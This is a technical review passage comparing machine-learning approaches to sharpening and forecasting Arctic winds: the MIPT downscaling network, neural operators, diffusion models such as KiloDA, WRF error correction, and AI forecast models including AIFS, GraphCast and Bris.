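Researchers in Russia had already combined WRF with machine learning. Mikhailov, Meshchaninov and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating regional weather forecasting by super-resolution and data-driven methods*, tested two ways of speeding up WRF forecasts for the Moscow region. One replaced WRF with a neural network. The other ran WRF on a coarse grid, which takes much less computing, and used a network to add the detail. They checked the results against ERA5 and local weather stations as well as WRF. Their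 study dealt with forecasts, unlike the published work on the MIPT network.

The MIPT network can process only maps of 210 by 280 points from one region. Newer work tries to free networks from a fixed grid. In October 2026, Yu, Wei and colleagues presented a neural operator in *Generalizable Neural Downscaling of Earth System Model Wind Fields*. A neural operator treats the wind as a continuous field and the grid as a set of points sampled from it, so the same network can sharpen output from climate models with different grids. Their network produces global winds at about 25 km in a single pass.

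The team trained the neural operator on pairs of ERA5 maps, an original and a coarsened copy. When the copy was five times coarser, the network's RMSE for wind speed was 73% lower than an interpolation-based method's, and its error in the 95th percentile of wind speed was 88% lower. The MIPT network sharpens its maps by about the same factor but reduces the RMSE by only 19%. Its task is much harder, so the smaller reduction does not mean it is a worse network. The coarse and fine maps in the global study differed only in detail, whereas ERA5 and WRF can also show a storm in different places. The neural operator's output is also only about as fine as the MIPT network's input.

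### Diffusion models and extreme winds

When ERA5 doesn't determine the position or strength of a storm, a network trained on squared error produces a blurred average of the possibilities. A diffusion model can instead generate several sharp maps, each showing one possibility.

It does this by learning to remove noise. In training, the software takes a fine-resolution wind map x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

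x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the mixture goes from looking like the original map to being almost pure noise. A neural network, often a U-Net, takes the mixture and t as input and learns to estimate the noise in the mixture.

To create a new map, the software works backwards from pure random noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the software removes a little of it. The last step leaves a clean wind map. Different starting noise leads to a different map.

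A diffusion model's maps are not blurred, even though its training usually involves squared error too. The first estimates are blurred, because almost nothing of a map is visible yet, but the software moves only a small way towards each estimate before making the next. If the remaining noise happens to look slightly more like a storm in the north than in the south, the next estimate gives more weight to a northern storm, and later steps increase that weight.

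In the earlier example, ERA5 maps correspond equally often to WRF winds of 10 m/s and 20 m/s at a given location. The MIPT network would tend to give 15 m/s every time, so an archive of its winds would never exceed 18 m/s there. A perfect diffusion model would give 20 m/s in half of its maps, so its archive would exceed 18 m/s as often as WRF does. Its maps still would not show which of the two winds occurred in a particular hour.

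*KiloDA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this technique to reconstruct winds on a 3 km grid in and around Shanxi, a mountainous province of China. Its diffusion model learned from a year of hourly WRF maps what realistic winds look like there. To reconstruct a given hour, the model uses only measurements from weather stations, without a WRF or ERA5 map of that hour. At each of its 1,000 steps, it compares the emerging map with the measurements and adjusts the map to reduce the difference.

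The team hid all 238 stations in one mountainous area and reconstructed the winds there from 1,102 stations elsewhere. KiloDA's median RMSE at the hidden stations was 1.26 m/s, 19% lower than ERA5's, and it was more accurate than ERA5 at two thirds of them. But in the windiest 5% of cases, its error was slightly larger than ERA5's. One possible reason is that the researchers generated ten maps for each hour and averaged their wind speeds, which lowers the typical error but brings back some of the blurring that diffusion is meant to avoid.

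KiloDA also uses WRF differently from the MIPT network. Zheng and colleagues found that WRF had larger errors than ERA5 at the stations but showed the variation from place to place more realistically. They therefore used WRF only to learn the structure of the wind and relied on measurements for the conditions in a given hour. The MIPT team trained its network to match WRF's map for every hour, including any storms that WRF put in the wrong place.

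This method can't be copied directly in the Arctic because there are too few stations. At Shanxi's station density, the area covered by the MIPT network would have about 7,500 stations, but Platonov and colleagues had only 95 in an even larger area. A diffusion model for the Barents and Kara Seas would probably need ERA5 maps to guide it, perhaps with satellite winds.

A diffusion model would also be slower. At the 157 maps per second that the MIPT network reached in training, 1,000 passes for every hour of a year would take more than 15 hours, longer than WRF needs. Many diffusion models use far fewer steps and so can take much less time, but generating several maps for each hour multiplies that time.

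Some evidence suggests that diffusion models help forecast strong winds. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies, one of which used a diffusion model to sharpen the surface forecasts of FuXi, a global AI model. The sharpened version, FuXi-Extreme, detected extreme wind, rain and temperature better than both FuXi and ECMWF's main physical forecast, but it was still less accurate than the physical forecast on the intensity of tropical cyclones.

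### Correcting WRF instead of imitating it

Krinitskiy worked with Golikov and colleagues on a network designed to remove errors from WRF forecasts for the same seas. It combines a U-Net with a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of a sequence to relate to one another. The transformer links successive hours, using the small maps in the middle of the U-Net.

One term in the loss function preserves fine detail by comparing how much each point differs from its surroundings before and after correction. Raising the wind by 1 m/s over a wide area leaves these differences unchanged, but smoothing away a narrow band of strong wind changes them and increases the loss.

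In an earlier version of this work, Golikov and colleagues used data from January 2019 to August 2023, including satellite winds and measurements from 46 weather stations. When they trained the U-Net with a transformer only on ERA5, it reduced the squared difference between WRF and ERA5 by about two thirds. At the stations, the squared error fell by 12% for temperature but rose by almost 3% for wind, so bringing the winds closer to ERA5 had not made them more accurate there. When the team also trained on station measurements, the corrected winds matched the stations better than ERA5's did.

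This result matters for the downscaling network because that network was also trained on a single gridded dataset, and most of its tests use the same dataset as the truth. The team could combine the two projects by first correcting its nine years of WRF winds with station and satellite data, then retraining the downscaling network on the corrected maps. The hard part would be keeping the fine detail intact, and the 2024 slides list measuring how well the correction preserves it as future work.

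### AI models that forecast directly

Some AI models can calculate future weather from the present state of the atmosphere, which the MIPT network cannot do. ECMWF runs one called AIFS alongside its physical model. The ensemble version produces 51 forecasts at a time, and ECMWF (2025) reported that it was up to 20% more accurate than leading physical models on many measures. ECMWF brought version 2 into use on 12 May 2026 and added eleven wave variables to the forecasts.

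The ensemble's grid spacing is still about 31 km, the same as ERA5's, so it would weaken small storms in much the same way. But this similarity makes AIFS a promising source of input for the MIPT network. Messori and colleagues described AIFS as one of several models trained mainly on reanalysis data, chiefly ERA5, and then adjusted to current analyses. The MIPT network learned to correct ERA5 maps, and AIFS maps may therefore resemble those more closely than maps from a 9 km physical forecast would. The MIPT team has not reported trying this combination.

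The closest test of such global models in Arctic conditions is *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026). It compared wind forecasts for up to three days ahead with measurements from 12 stations between 2016 and 2022. The models tested were Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and ECMWF's main physical model, all on a 0.25° grid.

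| Score for 10 m wind (m/s) | Physical forecast | GraphCast | FourCastNet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all cases | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.96 |
| Average error, all cases | −1.21 | −1.26 | −0.85 |
| RMSE, measured wind of 10.8 m/s or more | 6.05 | 6.01 | 5.77 |
| Average error, measured wind of 10.8 m/s or more | −5.50 | −5.43 | −4.97 |

The three were almost equally accurate overall, and all of them made strong winds about 5 m/s too weak. Part of this shortfall comes from how the researchers selected the cases. Hours chosen because the measured wind was strong include many when it was stronger than anyone could have expected, so even a well-calibrated forecast looks too weak. The errors were also largest at a station on a coastal ridge, where mountains channel the wind and air rushes downhill, so their coarse representation of the terrain is probably another cause. Chen and colleagues suggested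 finer regional models or downscaling methods that include the local terrain. The MIPT network does downscaling, but its input does not include terrain.

MET Norway, the country's weather service, builds the fine detail into the forecast model itself. Its AI model Bris has a grid of 2.5 km over the Nordic region and 31 km over the rest of the world. According to *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026), Bris first learned large-scale weather from 43 years of ERA5, then fine detail from about three years of analyses by MEPS, MET Norway's physical regional model. A full training takes 24,000 GPU-hours, according to *Enhancing a high resolution data-driven weather prediction model with surface descriptors* (2026). That is about 1,400 times the MIPT network's 17 hours, if that network was trained on a single GPU, but Bris learned to forecast the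 whole atmosphere, not only to sharpen wind maps.

Bris generates several different forecasts without the many steps of a diffusion model. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) describes a loss function based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates a whole set of forecasts together:

CRPS = (average distance from the forecasts to the true value) − ½ · (average distance between the forecasts)

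A lower score is better. If the true wind is equally likely to be 10 or 20 m/s, a set of forecasts that all give 15 m/s scores 5. A set in which half give 10 and half give 20 has an average distance of 5 from the truth and an average distance of 5 between forecasts, so it scores 5 minus half of 5, or 2.5. Training with this score therefore rewards a model for showing both possibilities, while training with squared error rewards it for predicting the 15 m/s average. The Bris team applied the score to waves of different lengths as well as to individual grid points, because otherwise the maps did not form realistic weather patterns.

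Ingstad, Haugen and colleagues reported in *Bris* that MET Norway was running the model in-house four times a day but had not yet put it into operational use. Each run took 20 minutes on two GPUs and produced 16 forecasts, each with hourly values for the next five days. In the studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, Bris forecast strong winds over Norway better than ECMWF's global physical model did, but MEPS was better for the strongest winds. In a summer 2023 windstorm in the Netherlands, Bris missed the highest winds near the centre. Those tests used a version that gives a single forecast, so they do not show how well the newer ensemble handles such storms.

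Bris is not yet an alternative for most of the MIPT network's area, because its fine grid covers the Nordic region. In slides from 2025, Kristiansen listed the Arctic as another focus area for the model. CARRA2 would be an obvious source of training data for an Arctic version, since it has the same 2.5 km grid spacing and covers the Barents and Kara Seas.

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext is a global model best known for its tropical cyclone forecasts. Darth Sahara reported that its three-day cyclone forecasts are about as accurate as conventional two-day forecasts. Earlier AI models predicted cyclone tracks well but intensity poorly. WeatherNext improved on intensity even though its atmospheric data are fairly coarse, which suggests that coarse maps contain more information about a storm's strength than researchers had assumed. Coarse maps could be similarly informative about polar lows, but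 WeatherNext was also trained on records of past tropical cyclones, and the records of polar lows are much shorter and less consistent. None of these tests of AI forecasts measured accuracy for polar lows.

### What is new about the MIPT network

The method is standard, as DeepRU shows. Squared error is the usual loss for this kind of task, but it causes blurring, and by 2025 other groups were using alternatives such as diffusion models to avoid this.

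In *Review No. 2*, the reviewer called the manuscript's comparison with existing results extremely sparse. The reviewer asked what its "progress" in adding detail to geophysical data consisted of, since machine learning had long been used for that purpose, and what the authors had added to known methods of finding vortices. In reply, the authors rewrote the abstract and conclusion and shortened the account of vortex methods, but did not list what was new. The reviewer found the revised manuscript substantially better and recommended publication after minor changes.

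The work's clearest contribution is its focus on two seas with very few measurements. The team produced nine years of detailed winds for these seas and trained a network specifically for them. CARRA2 now covers both seas in more detail, but it became available for the full period only after the paper was published.

The MIPT study also stands out for testing its network with tracked vortices. Höhlein and colleagues and the KiloDA team judged their winds mainly by errors at individual points and by general statistics, without following weather systems from hour to hour. The MIPT paper traces the first systematic method for judging a model by the weather objects it produces to a 2006 paper. Applying this approach to sharpened Arctic winds was a useful step, although the test did not check whether individual vortices matched.

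Later work on atmospheric rivers, long bands of very moist air, supports this choice of test. Messori and colleagues cited a 2026 study in which AI models scored better than physical models on point-by-point measures of moisture transport, but produced atmospheric rivers that were too small, too weak and too smooth.
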